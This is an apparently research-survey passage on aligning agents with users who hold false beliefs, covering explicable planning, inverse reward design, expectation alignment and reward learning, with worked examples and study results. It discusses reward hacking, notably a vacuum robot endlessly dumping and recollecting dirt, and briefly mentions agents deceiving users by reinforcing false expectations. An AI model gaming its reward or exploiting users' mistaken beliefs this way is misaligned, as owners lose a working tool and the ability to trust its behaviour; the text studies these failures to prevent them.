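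Explicable and predictable behaviour fits the user's existing model of the robot, while legible behaviour adds to that model. Legibility could therefore help a user notice that the robot is pursuing the wrong goal in time to stop it.

Other researchers use these terms differently. Zhang and colleagues compare legibility to their own "predictability", which concerns how easily people can guess the robot's next task. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) uses "explicable" for a policy that makes the AI's intentions easy to infer, which is legibility in the table above.

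### Measuring the distance

If the robot has a model of what the user believes, it can work out which plans the user expects and compare its own plan with them. In a factory, for example, this model might come from the usual way of doing a job. The robot can count the actions the plans share, compare the states they pass through, or check whether the same actions make later ones possible. *Explicability as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) combined such measures by fitting a formula to people's feedback on plans. In tests with a simulated car and a delivery robot, people gave the resulting plans higher scores than the optimal ones.

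Finding plans that the user expects is harder than finding efficient ones, because a later action can make the whole plan look better or worse. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a car that turns left into a parking space and only then switches on its left indicator. Every action looks sensible until the last. The planner therefore has to keep searching after it finds a first plan, up to a limit on plan cost.

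Software that has no model of the user's beliefs can learn directly from people's reactions. In Zhang and colleagues' method, people watch a plan and label each action with the task it seems to serve. An action that seems to serve no task counts as inexplicable. The software learns from these examples to predict how people would label new plans.

They tested this on a robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift, but looked just like the light ones. The plan that took the least effort sometimes included extra steps to avoid lifting a heavy block, which looks wasteful to anyone who can't tell the blocks apart. Thirteen people watched videos of two plans for each of eight problems, labelled the actions and scored each plan out of 10.

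| | Actions that seemed to help build the tower | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan | 77.8% | 6.92 |
| Explicable plan | 97.3% | 9.65 |

The researchers chose problems where the most efficient plan was likely to look odd, so the results don't show how often a robot would need this method. The loss of efficiency may be modest. In a separate simulation, planning for predictability lengthened a rover's plans from 23.1 steps to 24.6 on average.

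### Agents that learn a policy

A policy can produce different behaviour on different runs, so there may be no single plan to compare. Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, compare probabilities instead. Their agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^H)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of each trajectory under the agent's policy, and $p^H$ is the probability the user would assign to it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when the two match and grows when the agent often follows trajectories that the user thinks are very unlikely.

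The software estimates $p^H$ by having people choose which of two short clips they expected more. From these choices, it learns a score for each step that combines how likely the user thinks the agent's action is and how likely they think its result is. Learning is easier because the software doesn't need to separate the two. But the score alone can't show which belief is false, so it gives the agent little basis for an explanation.

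Gong and Zhang first tested the method with simulated users who wrongly believed that the agent would slip on ice and could easily cross sand. The agent took the sandy route these users expected when sand only slowed it down, but took the icy route when sand could trap it. Gong and Zhang had tuned $\lambda$ by hand, so the result shows that a sensible compromise exists, but not that an agent would find it on its own.

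They then studied a simulated car on a sleety road, where braking works badly. Fourteen people whose answers passed a check rated how much four factors mattered, such as average speed and distance to the car in front, and these ratings became the reward function. Twelve of the 14 expected the car to slow down effectively when it braked on sleet. The same people compared clips to supply the expectations, and 11 new people then rated three policies for when the car in front suddenly slows:

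| Policy | What the car does | Average rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward | Changes lanes at once | 5.0 |
| Follows expectations only | Brakes in its lane and gets dangerously close | 5.9 |
| Combines the two | Brakes, then changes lanes | 7.6 |

The reward came from people's stated priorities, yet the policy that maximised it got the lowest rating. Gong and Zhang attribute this to the false belief about braking. The raters may also have disliked something that the four factors left out, such as a sudden swerve. The statistical test shows that the three ratings differ overall (p = 0.037), but it does not show that the combined policy was rated higher than braking alone.

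The raters also scored the car that nearly crashed slightly above the one that avoided the danger, so approval is a poor test of safety. A weighted sum does not prevent this problem, because a large enough $\lambda$ can outweigh any loss. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) instead has the agent conform to the user's expectations as closely as it can while keeping both the safety risk and the loss of reward within set bounds.

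Limiting how much reward an agent may give up relies on the reward being right. Suppose the vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt must earn at least half the highest possible total. Cleaning both squares earns only 34% of what it would get by endlessly dumping dirt and collecting it again, so the limit would forbid the behaviour its owner expects.

### Choosing between explaining and conforming

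A robot can also explain a little and conform a little. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, have it choose a plan $\pi$ and a set of facts $\mathcal{E}$ to tell the user, so as to minimise

$$|\mathcal{E}| + w\,\big(C(\pi, \mathcal{M}^R) - C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R}\big)$$

The plan must be optimal in the user's model once the user knows those facts. The first term counts the facts, and the second is the plan's extra cost, weighted by $w$. A high $w$ favours the robot's best plan with a full explanation, while a low $w$ favours a plan that needs little explaining.

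In their example, a robot in a damaged building has to take a photograph. Its commander's old map shows a route that is now blocked. The robot's best plan uses a gap left by a collapsed wall, but to justify that plan the robot would have to report three changes to the map. The robot could instead clear some rubble and follow a more familiar route, which is slower but requires reporting only one change. The commander's own plan is impossible, so even the most explicable plan needs some explanation.

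Their study of 27 people, mentioned earlier in connection with requests for explanations, gives averages for three kinds of plan. The last column, calculated from those averages, shows when each option has the lowest overall cost.

| Plan | Facts to explain | Plan cost | Cheapest if explaining one fact costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 | Less than 2 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 | Between 2 and 7.5 |
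| Plan the user expects | 0 | 16 | More than 7.5 |

The averages come from different sets of maps, so the thresholds are only illustrative. The right weight probably also varies between people. Participants seemed to fall into two groups, one much keener to ask for explanations than the other. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest learning the weight for each user.

Explaining becomes more attractive when a task repeats, because the user needs to hear a fact only once, while a robot that conforms must take the extra actions every time. Another of their examples is a Mars rover that, after an upgrade, no longer has to empty its store between samples. An observer who knows only the old, cautious routine expects five additional actions before the rover takes a photograph. Explaining the differences could require up to six facts. If stating a fact takes as much effort as an action, conforming takes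 less effort for one photograph (five actions against six facts), but explaining takes less for two (six facts against ten actions).

A reasonable rule of thumb is to compare the effort of explaining once with the efficiency lost each time the agent conforms, multiplied by the number of times the task will recur. The effort of explaining should include the user's effort to understand, which Chakraborti and colleagues' formula leaves out. Conforming makes most sense when the task is a one-off or communication is difficult, as it can be on Mars. If the expected behaviour is dangerous, or the user is about to choose another objective, the agent should explain even if the comparison favours conforming.

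Some actions show the user what the robot would otherwise have to explain. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that if the user sees the robot open a door, the robot doesn't have to say that the door was unlocked. Similarly, a robot that pushes a crate out of the corridor while its user watches shows why the corridor was blocked.

### When the user expects the wrong behaviour

Conforming to the user's expectations can make up for a misspecified objective. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's owner expects it to clean both squares and stop, and any other policy has a distance of 1 from that policy. Dumping earns 3.45 points more than cleaning, so a machine with $\lambda$ above 3.45 will clean the floor.

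But the same approach can make a good objective worse. In the two-switch example, the user had the switches mixed up and expected the agent to press switch 1, but rewarding the safe state made it press switch 2 and earn 9 points. If pressing switch 2 counts as a distance of 1 and $\lambda$ is above 9, the agent presses switch 1 as the user expected and ends up in the unsafe state.

The expected behaviour produces the outcome the user wants in the first case but not in the second. $D(\pi)$ doesn't distinguish the two cases because it measures only whether the agent acts as predicted. An agent that knew which outcomes the user expected could look for another way to achieve them.

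Conforming can also be impossible. In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues, customers expect a restaurant robot to drive between two tables, but it can't fit and always has to go around. The restaurant could put up barriers to make the obstruction obvious. In a simulation that assumed customers would grow less surprised with repetition, the barriers weren't worth installing for a single delivery, but they were when the robot might serve each customer up to ten times. Barriers change what customers believe, so they work more like an explanation than like conforming.

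When conforming succeeds, it hides the user's mistake. An agent could even do this on purpose. *Explicability as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* suggests future research on agents that deceive people by conforming to or reinforcing their false expectations. Gong and Zhang assume that watching the agent doesn't easily change the user's false belief. They think this is reasonable for deep-seated biases but not for simple gaps in information. The vacuum cleaner's owner has such a gap. After months of clean floors, they have good reason to think that rewarding a machine for the dirt it collects works well, and they may give the same reward to a new machine that makes no attempt to conform.

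## Recovering the intended goal from a mistaken specification

An agent can treat the objective it is given as evidence of what the user wanted. It works out which goals would have made that objective look like a good choice to someone with the user's beliefs, then finds its own way to achieve them instead of matching the behaviour the user expects.

### Inverse reward design

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, whose robot must reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward with those in mind. If the robot later comes to lava and takes the reward literally, it may drive straight in, because Alice never set a penalty for lava.

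Alice's reward is good evidence of how she feels about grass and dirt, but no evidence of how she feels about lava. To capture this, the method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce behaviour they really want in the environment they have in mind. Let $\tilde M$ be that environment, $\tilde w$ the reward Alice wrote, and $w$ a candidate for what she truly wants. Each reward is a list of weights on features, such as the number of steps on grass. If $\tilde\phi$ stands for the average feature totals when the robot pursues $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$, then

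$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

The product $w^\top\tilde\phi$ is how much Alice would value that behaviour if $w$ were her true reward. A higher $\beta$ means assuming a more careful designer, and $P(w)$ is how plausible $w$ is before anyone sees the reward Alice wrote. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written. Computing it exactly would require solving a planning problem for each of those rewards, so the researchers approximate it.

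Because $\tilde M$ contains no lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour there, so the formula does not change the robot's beliefs about lava. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that a step on lava loses 20 points and a 90% chance that it loses 1, like any other step. It can reach the target in eight steps on dirt or in four steps, one of them on lava. The shortcut loses an average of $0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 23 = 5.9$ points, while the dirt route loses 8. A robot that plans with the average reward, as Ratner and colleagues proposed, therefore drives into the lava.

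Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot prepare for the worst plausible reward. It could lose 23 points on the shortcut and would lose 8 on the dirt path, so it takes the dirt path. But it will also avoid unfamiliar things the designer would have liked, such as a pot of gold. The researchers suggest having the robot ask the designer more questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) does this by having the designer compare reward functions.

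The researchers tested the method on simulated maps. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In one version, the robot had two sensors that agreed on every terrain the designer knew, but one classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. The robot headed for the real target, where both sensors agreed. In harder versions, the robot received 50 noisy numbers for each square and had no lava detector. It still entered lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sometimes misidentified lava as the target. No human designer took part, and in the simpler versions the researchers picked the stated reward at random.

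### What the designer must have predicted correctly

Inverse reward design can work even if the designer didn't foresee lava. But the robot must know which environment the designer had in mind and what its own actions do there, and the designer must have predicted fairly well how the robot would behave there.

The vacuum cleaner shows why the first requirement matters. Suppose its owner could have chosen either of two rewards, for dirt collected or for clean squares, and truly wants one of the same two things. They chose dirt collected. With $\beta = 1$ and a machine that behaves optimally, the chance of that choice is:

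| Environment used for $\tilde M$ | If the owner wants dirt collected | If the owner wants clean squares |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's model, without dumping | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The machine's own model | 0.97 | 0.000003 |

The owner expects both rewards to lead to a clean floor, so the choice between them is no evidence of what the owner wants. The machine predicts that the reward for dirt collected would lead it to dump dirt and collect it again endlessly. If it assumes the owner foresaw this when choosing that reward, it will be almost certain that the owner wanted the dumping.

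A machine that uses the owner's model remains uncertain which of the two rewards is right, so it has to plan for the worst case. Cleaning both squares earns 1.81 points if the reward is for dirt collected and 18.1 if it is for clean squares, while dumping earns 5.26 under either. Cleaning has the lower worst case, so the machine would choose dumping. But the two kinds of points aren't comparable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that rewards need a reference point, and they got their best results by measuring each candidate reward relative to the behaviour in the designer's environment. Cleaning then scores 0 under both rewards, while dumping gains 3.45 points for dirt collected but loses 12.84 for clean squares, so the machine cleans the floor.

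Inverse reward design can therefore repair a belief error if someone tells the machine what its owner believes. It is much less useful against a reasoning error. One reward in Booth and colleagues' study made it best to stand at the water and drink forever, and inverse reward design would treat this as the behaviour its designer wanted. Lowering $\beta$ allows for more mistakes but treats them as random, whereas most of the study's designers made the same one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover systematic errors, and leave these and studies with people to future work.

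### A plan with a ladder

A user can reveal more by describing how they would do the task. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan return to the user who asks a household robot for tea. The user also gives the robot a plan to fetch the ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb it, take the good tea leaves and make the tea. They don't know that the robot can't climb ladders. If the robot ignored the plan and aimed only for "tea is made", it would use the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard.

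The robot instead simulates the plan in the user's model and lists the facts that would be true at the end. If the plan would have satisfied the user, everything they want must be on this list. A small version might contain five facts: the tea is made, it contains good leaves, it contains water, the ladder is next to the cupboard, and the robot has used the ladder. The user stated only the first. The robot then proceeds as follows:

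1. If it can't achieve even the stated goal, it reports that no plan exists.
2. It looks for a plan that achieves every fact on the list. If it finds one, it carries it out without asking anything.
3. Otherwise, it asks about the unstated facts one at a time. If the user wants a fact, it adds that fact to the goal, and stops if the larger goal is impossible.
4. If the user doesn't want a fact, it drops it and looks for a plan that achieves all the others, including those it hasn't asked about.

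Suppose the robot can carry the ladder and reach the good leaves with a long arm. The only fact it can't make true is that the ladder was used. If the user says this doesn't matter, the robot makes good tea with water. It also leaves the ladder next to the cupboard, since it never asked whether the user cared about the ladder being there.

This robot tries to match only the outcome the user expects, so unlike a robot that plans explicable behaviour, it can reach that outcome in a way the user would not have predicted.

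### Choosing the questions

The robot uses the user's plan to guess which facts they care about. The plan takes five actions, while the user's model would allow tea with poor leaves in two, so something must explain the extra effort. For each fact $f$, the robot finds the shortest plan in the user's model that achieves both $f$ and the stated goal. The closer its length $C_f$ is to the length $C$ of the user's plan, the more likely it is that the user wants $f$:

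$$p(f) \propto e^{-\beta\,|C - C_f|}$$

With $\beta = 1$, as in the experiments, the small version gives these weights:

| Unstated fact | Shortest plan | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Good leaves | 5 actions | 1 |
| Ladder used | 5 actions | 1 |
| Ladder next to the cupboard | 4 actions | 0.37 |
| Made with water | 2 actions | 0.05 |

Water comes last, although the user would certainly object to tea without it. Every plan the user can imagine includes water, so wanting it doesn't explain any extra effort. This affects only the order of the questions, since the robot never drops a fact without asking.

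The algorithm then ranks the questions by roughly how likely the answer is to settle whether an acceptable plan exists. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's version of the tea task, which had at most eight questions, it asked 4.2 on average over ten runs. Only the question about using the ladder matters, and asking all eight in random order would take 4.5 questions on average to reach it, so the ranking hardly helped. This may be because the formula gives weights, not probabilities. If the program treated the ladder's weight of 1 as a probability, every question would get the same value and the order would be arbitrary.

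Tulli and colleagues later proved, for a similar problem, that the best strategy is to ask first about the outcomes the agent can't achieve at all. The agent has to ask about these anyway, because one "yes" means no acceptable plan exists. In the tea example, the agent would need to ask only one question.

### How hard the problem is

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that it is *PSPACE-hard* to decide whether the robot can find an acceptable plan within a given number of questions. The problem is therefore at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with input size. No known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time.

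The proof takes an arbitrary planning problem and constructs a user who wrongly believes that the robot has an action that achieves the goal at once, so the user's plan is just that action. To help this user, the robot has to solve the original planning problem, which is PSPACE-hard in general. The difficulty therefore comes from planning, and the proof doesn't show that choosing which questions to ask adds to it.

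They tested the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems, running each one ten times. For each problem, they hid a random fact from the goal they gave the robot and created the user's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects.

| Type of problem | Unstated facts | Solved without questions | Average questions on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 3–8 | 0 of 5 | 2.6–7.3 |
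| Drivers and trucks | 21–26 | 4 of 5 | 14.1 |
| Elevators | 24–25 | 3 of 5 | 6.7 and 14 |
| Delivering packages | 12–13 | 2 of 5 | 9.8–10.8 |
| Planetary rovers | 42–69 | 4 of 5 | 29.3 |

The algorithm needed no questions for 13 of the problems, because the robot could achieve everything on the list. On the other 12, it asked about 63% of the unstated facts overall, and nearly all of them in the block problems. Most of the reduction in questions therefore came from first checking whether any were needed. The computation never took more than about 35 seconds, but few people would patiently answer the 29 questions it asked about a rover.

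The method also needs a user who can supply a complete plan that works in their own model. Someone who knows what they want but can't plan the task gives the robot little evidence of their goal. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gives language models a similar problem.

### From a reward to possible expectations

The algorithm in *Expectation Alignment* doesn't need a plan from the user. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the agent knows the reward and the user's model, and that the user expects the agent never to enter certain forbidden states and to visit certain required ones.

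It might seem that states with low rewards are forbidden and states with high rewards are required. But people also reward helpful steps along the way, and they may give no points at all to states they think are unavoidable or impossible. The algorithm therefore looks at the behaviour the user would have predicted. If the user accepted the reward after correctly working out all its optimal policies in their own model, none of those policies can enter a forbidden state, and all of them must visit every required state. So a state is:

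- *possibly forbidden* if no optimal policy in the user's model visits it
- *possibly required* if every optimal policy in the user's model visits it.

Software can check this without listing the policies by using *linear programming*, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. The unknowns are the occupancy frequencies $x(s,a)$, which can't be negative. To test state $s_i$, the program solves

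$$\begin{aligned}
\max_x\ & \sum_a x(s_i,a)\\
\text{subject to}\ & \sum_a x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\delta(s,s_0) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\,T^H(s',a',s) \quad \text{for every } s\\
& \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,R(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,V^*
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\delta(s,s_0)$ is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the rest, and $V^*$ is the best possible total in the user's model. The first constraint ensures that some policy could produce these frequencies, and the second that this policy is optimal. If the maximum is zero, no optimal policy visits $s_i$, so it is possibly forbidden. Testing whether $s_i$ is possibly required means adding a constraint that sets the state's frequency to zero. If the program then has no solution, every optimal policy visits $s_i$.

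### Six squares

Consider a robot on this grid:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | B | C |
| D | E | F (goal) |

The robot can move only right or down, and it stays in F once it gets there. The user gives it one point for each step in F. They believe a locked door keeps it out of B, leaving A, D, E, F as the only route. They don't want the robot in C, where there is a new carpet, but they haven't mentioned this because they think it could get there only through B. In fact, the door to B is open and a crate blocks D. The robot can go A, B, C, F or A, B, E, F, and both routes earn the same total. The reward is misspecified because one of the optimal policies crosses the carpet.

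In the user's model, B and C are possibly forbidden, and A, D, E and F are possibly required. The robot now looks for a policy in its own model that departs from these conditions as little as possible. Each uncertain state gets a variable $d$, which can't be negative and measures the departure. The program minimises the sum of these variables, subject to

$$x(s_i) - d_i = 0 \ \text{ if } s_i \text{ is possibly forbidden}, \qquad x(s_j) + d_j \ge \varepsilon \ \text{ if } s_j \text{ is possibly required}$$

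where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.059$, the best policy goes through E:

| Square | Status | Frequency in the user's model | Frequency for the robot | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Possibly required | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | Possibly forbidden | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| C | Possibly forbidden | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Possibly required | 0.09 | 0 | 0.059 |
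| E | Possibly required | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0 |
| F | Possibly required | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 |

The robot asks only about states where $d$ is positive, so it asks "Do I need to avoid B?" and "Do I need to visit D?" If the user says no to both, the robot drops those conditions and solves the program again. Every $d$ is now zero, and the robot goes A, B, E, F, avoiding the carpet without having asked about it. If the user says yes to either question, that condition becomes a strict constraint. Neither constraint can be met here, so the robot reports that there is no solution. In a larger grid it might find another route, or a new conflict to ask about. The loop always ends because, at worst, the robot asks about every state.

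### A missing threshold

The paper prints the condition for possibly required states with 0 in place of $\varepsilon$:

$$x(s_j) + d_j \ge 0$$

Neither quantity can be negative, so every policy satisfies this with $d_j = 0$, whether or not it visits the state. The strict constraint applied after a user confirms a required state has the same problem. This may be only a misprint, and the code behind the experiments may be correct. But an algorithm that followed the constraints as printed would never ask about D, and a robot able to wait could stand in A forever without violating any of them.

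The vacuum cleaner whose owner doesn't know about dumping is an even clearer case. A machine that repeatedly sucks up the dirt on square A and dumps it again alternates between two states: the starting state, and one in which A is clean, B is dirty and the dirt is inside the machine. Both occur in the behaviour the owner expects, so neither is possibly forbidden. The printed program would therefore accept endless dumping without asking any questions. With a positive threshold, the machine must also reach the state in which both squares are clean. Cleaning the floor meets every condition, so the machine doesn't need to ask anything.

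Writing "greater than 0" wouldn't work either, because linear programs can't use strict inequalities. The threshold has to be positive but no higher than the frequency of any visit that should count. In a deterministic world with $n$ states, a policy that always takes the same action in a given state reaches any state it ever visits within $n-1$ steps. That state's frequency is therefore at least $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{n-1}$, which gives the 0.059 in the six-square example. If actions had uncertain effects, the threshold would have to be lower.

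Even a suitable threshold leaves two problems. First, the solution may be a policy that acts at random. If two required states lie down different one-way corridors, the robot can satisfy both conditions by choosing a corridor at random, even though it misses one of them on every run. Second, the program ignores the reward once it has found the uncertain states, so it may choose a needlessly slow policy. For example, the vacuum cleaner could dump its dirt a few times before cleaning the floor.

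### Results on larger grids

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid, in four sizes each, with five random versions of every size. The simulated user wanted the robot to reach a goal and avoid some random squares, and had slightly wrong beliefs about the grid. For example, the user might not know about a movable walkway or might be wrong about where the puddles were. The ranges below cover the averages for the four sizes:

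| Kind of grid | Questions | Seconds | Expectations violated by the comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 2.2–14.3 | 8–139 | 1.6–3.6 |
| Obstacles | 2.4–11.8 | 10–135 | 1.4–6 |
| Four rooms | 1.4–4.4 | 3–225 | 1–1.4 |
| Puddles | 2.4–5 | 13–133 | 0.9–1.3 |
| Maze | 1.7–7.5 | 6–35 | 1–1.5 |

The robot averaged the most questions, 14.3, on a grid of 121 squares, so it asked about only a small share of the squares. Another querying method, which looks for the questions that most reduce the worst possible regret, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes because it had to compare an exponential number of policies.

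The comparison method in the last column is a simplified version of inverse reward design, so its violations are weak evidence about the original. It gives a high reward to every possibly required state and a negative one to every possibly forbidden state, then maximises the total. Unlike the original, it doesn't compare candidate rewards or plan for the worst case. If the vacuum cleaner got one point per step in a possibly required state, endless dumping would tie with cleaning the floor at 10 points, although the full method chooses to clean when given the owner's model and a sensible reference point. The simplified method also couldn't ask questions, while its competitor could and got perfect answers.

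With such answers and a correct threshold, the Expectation Alignment algorithm can't return a policy that violates an expectation. The rates at which it found an acceptable policy and reported that none existed would therefore be more informative, but the paper doesn't give them.

Real users would also make mistakes. Rani and colleagues found that people tend to include more in an objective than it needs. If they do the same when answering questions, an unnecessary "yes" will become a strict constraint and could rule out every good policy. Users may also not recognise a state from its description, especially if it involves something they think is impossible.

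### When the user reasons badly or their beliefs are unknown

The algorithm assumes that the user correctly worked out the optimal policies. An owner who knows about dumping but didn't think it through breaks this assumption. Endless dumping is optimal in this owner's model too, so the algorithm treats it as something they accepted and has no basis for checking whether they want a clean floor.

In an appendix, Mechergui and Sreedharan propose a remedy that assumes users are more likely to predict policies with higher totals but may predict others. The probability of predicting a policy is proportional to $e^{\beta V}$, where $V$ is its total in the user's model. With $\beta = 1$, this owner would be about 30 times as likely to predict dumping as cleaning. The algorithm then considers every policy whose probability is above a chosen cut-off. A state is possibly forbidden if at least one of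 these policies avoids it, and possibly required if at least one visits it. This protects the owner only if the cut-off is low enough to include cleaning, but a lower cut-off leaves more states to ask about. They didn't test this version.

All three methods also need to know what the user believed. Tulli and colleagues relax this requirement by giving the agent a set of possible user models. The agent treats a state as a possible unstated goal if it is a bottleneck (unavoidable) in at least one of these models. The set can be infinite, because bottlenecks depend on which transitions are possible and not on their exact probabilities. The agent then chooses its questions to minimise the number it expects to need.

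On 4×4 grids, this took an average of 2.0 to 3.3 questions, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 when asking about every candidate. On 8×8 grids, it took about 3, compared with about 12 in three of the four environments, though the calculations took more than five minutes. The set of models still has to include one with the right bottlenecks, but if it includes too many models, a large share of the grid becomes a possible goal. These users were simulated as well, and Tulli and colleagues plan studies with people to find out how burdensome the questions are.

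## Learning from feedback given under false beliefs

Instead of writing an objective, a user can give the agent feedback by demonstrating a task, correcting its plans or choosing between two clips of its behaviour. In *reward learning*, software looks for a reward function that would explain this feedback. The user doesn't have to turn their wishes into numbers, but their feedback still depends on what they think the agent's actions will cause, as well as on what they want.

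### A safe shortcut

Suppose a robot can reach the front door in 4 steps across a tiled landing at the top of the stairs, or in 10 steps on carpet. The user wants it to arrive quickly without falling, so they subtract 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall. The robot never slips on tiles, but the user thinks it has a 20% chance of falling down the stairs on that route. They expect the robot to lose $4 + 20 = 24$ points on the tiles and 10 on the carpet. When the robot asks which route they prefer, they choose the carpet.

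Reward learning software often assumes that people tend to choose the option with the higher total, and do so more reliably when the difference is large:

$$P(\text{carpet}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_{\text{carpet}}-R_{\text{tiles}})}}$$

Suppose the robot starts out 99% sure that the user loses a point for each step, and allows a 1% chance that they gain a point because they like long routes. What it learns from the choice depends on what it assumes about the user's beliefs:

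| The robot assumes the user thinks | Chance of choosing carpet if they dislike long routes | Chance if they like long routes | Robot's new estimate that they like long routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tiles are safe | 0.25% | 99.75% | 80% |
| There is a 20% risk of a fall | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 1% |

A robot that assumes its user knows the tiles are safe will conclude from a single answer that the user probably likes long routes. If the user gives the same answer again, the robot's estimate of that probability rises to 99.9%, so collecting more feedback makes the mistake worse. The robot will then take the long way round even in a house without stairs.

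The mistake also depends on which rewards the software can represent. If it can assign points to types of floor, it may infer that the user dislikes tiles. This mistake does less damage, although the robot will then avoid the kitchen too.

### The slippery-cliff trial

*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) tested whether changing people's beliefs changes their feedback. In a randomised trial, 211 people, mostly undergraduates, helped an elf plan routes to a cookie across a grid full of holes. On stable ground, the best route runs straight past the holes. On slippery ground, an elf on a tile next to a hole has a one-in-three chance of slipping towards it, so a detour is better.

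Everyone had the same goal, to reach the cookie without falling. Half of them planned routes over dry grass and half over ice and snow. They then read one of two texts, assigned at random. The safe text began "Relax: Stable Ground!" and explained that Elfie would not slip at the edges. The danger text began "BE CAREFUL!" and explained that she might. Participants rated how likely she was to slip on a route beside the holes, then gave three types of feedback in random order:

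- In the comparison game, they chose between two routes.
- In the correction game, they dragged points on a planned route to change it.
- In the off-switch game, they placed obstacles that stopped Elfie's plan and made her replan from there.

Shaheen and colleagues scored feedback by how closely the resulting routes resembled the best routes for slippery ground. They split the effect of the text into an indirect effect, which passes through the participant's rating of the danger, and a direct effect, which does not. The numbers below are in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean the safe text lowered the rating or made the feedback less cautious.

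| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the text on perceived danger | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Indirect effect on feedback (95% interval) | −0.593 (−0.920 to −0.292) | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) |
| Direct effect on feedback | −0.475 | −0.662 |

The indirect effect is the effect of the text on perceived danger multiplied by the effect of perceived danger on feedback. On grass, for example, one extra standard deviation of perceived danger went with 0.448 more caution, so the indirect effect was $-1.326 \times 0.448$, or about −0.59. The indirect effects on grass and ice did not differ significantly.

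The direct effects are also large, since the rating accounts for about 56% of the text's total effect on grass and only 33% on ice. A single five-point rating is a crude measure of people's beliefs, so part of the direct effect may come from beliefs it missed. But "Relax" and "BE CAREFUL!" also tell people how to feel, and some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Shaheen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by describing the ground instead of telling people which route to choose.

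The split is less certain than the overall effect of the text, because the study randomized which text people read but not how dangerous they thought the edges were. A naturally cautious person might rate the danger high and also prefer detours. The analysis adjusts for each participant's earlier ratings and an earlier route they drew, which should partly correct for this.

The researchers found no significant difference between the three types of feedback. Replacing comparisons with corrections therefore seems unlikely to solve the problem, although a larger study might find that some types are affected less than others.

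Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan. Seeing this would have taught them how slippery the ground was and blurred the comparison. A user who watches a real robot cross the tiles safely may change their mind, though a cautious user may never let it try. The trial also did not train an agent on the feedback, so it did not measure how much damage the false beliefs would do.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

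A user who understands the world perfectly may still overestimate how well the agent will act in it. For example, a user might compare two clips of a self-driving car, one on a short road along a cliff and the other on a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if the user rewards a clumsy car for taking it, the car may learn to choose that road and then drive off the edge.

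The usual models of people's preferences leave this out. Most assume that people compare the rewards earned within each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this fails. One car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has lost no points so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second. The paper proposes instead that people compare how far the decisions in each clip fall short of the best possible ones. This model predicted real preferences better, but it assumes that the agent will act optimally after the clip ends.

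Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace the optimal policy with $\pi_b$, the policy the user thinks the agent will have after training (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). The chance of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(A_1-A_2)}}, \qquad A_i = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{clip } i} \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)$$

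$A^{\pi_b}(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is in state $s$ than what the user thinks the agent would normally do there. A higher $\alpha$ means more consistent choices.

Dandekar and colleagues offer a proof, for small problems with consistent users, that a user who misjudges the value of one action by $\delta$ lowers the trained policy's performance by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. They measure $\delta$ from the nearest belief that would have led the user to give the feedback that produces the best trained policy, but the bound can fail under this definition.

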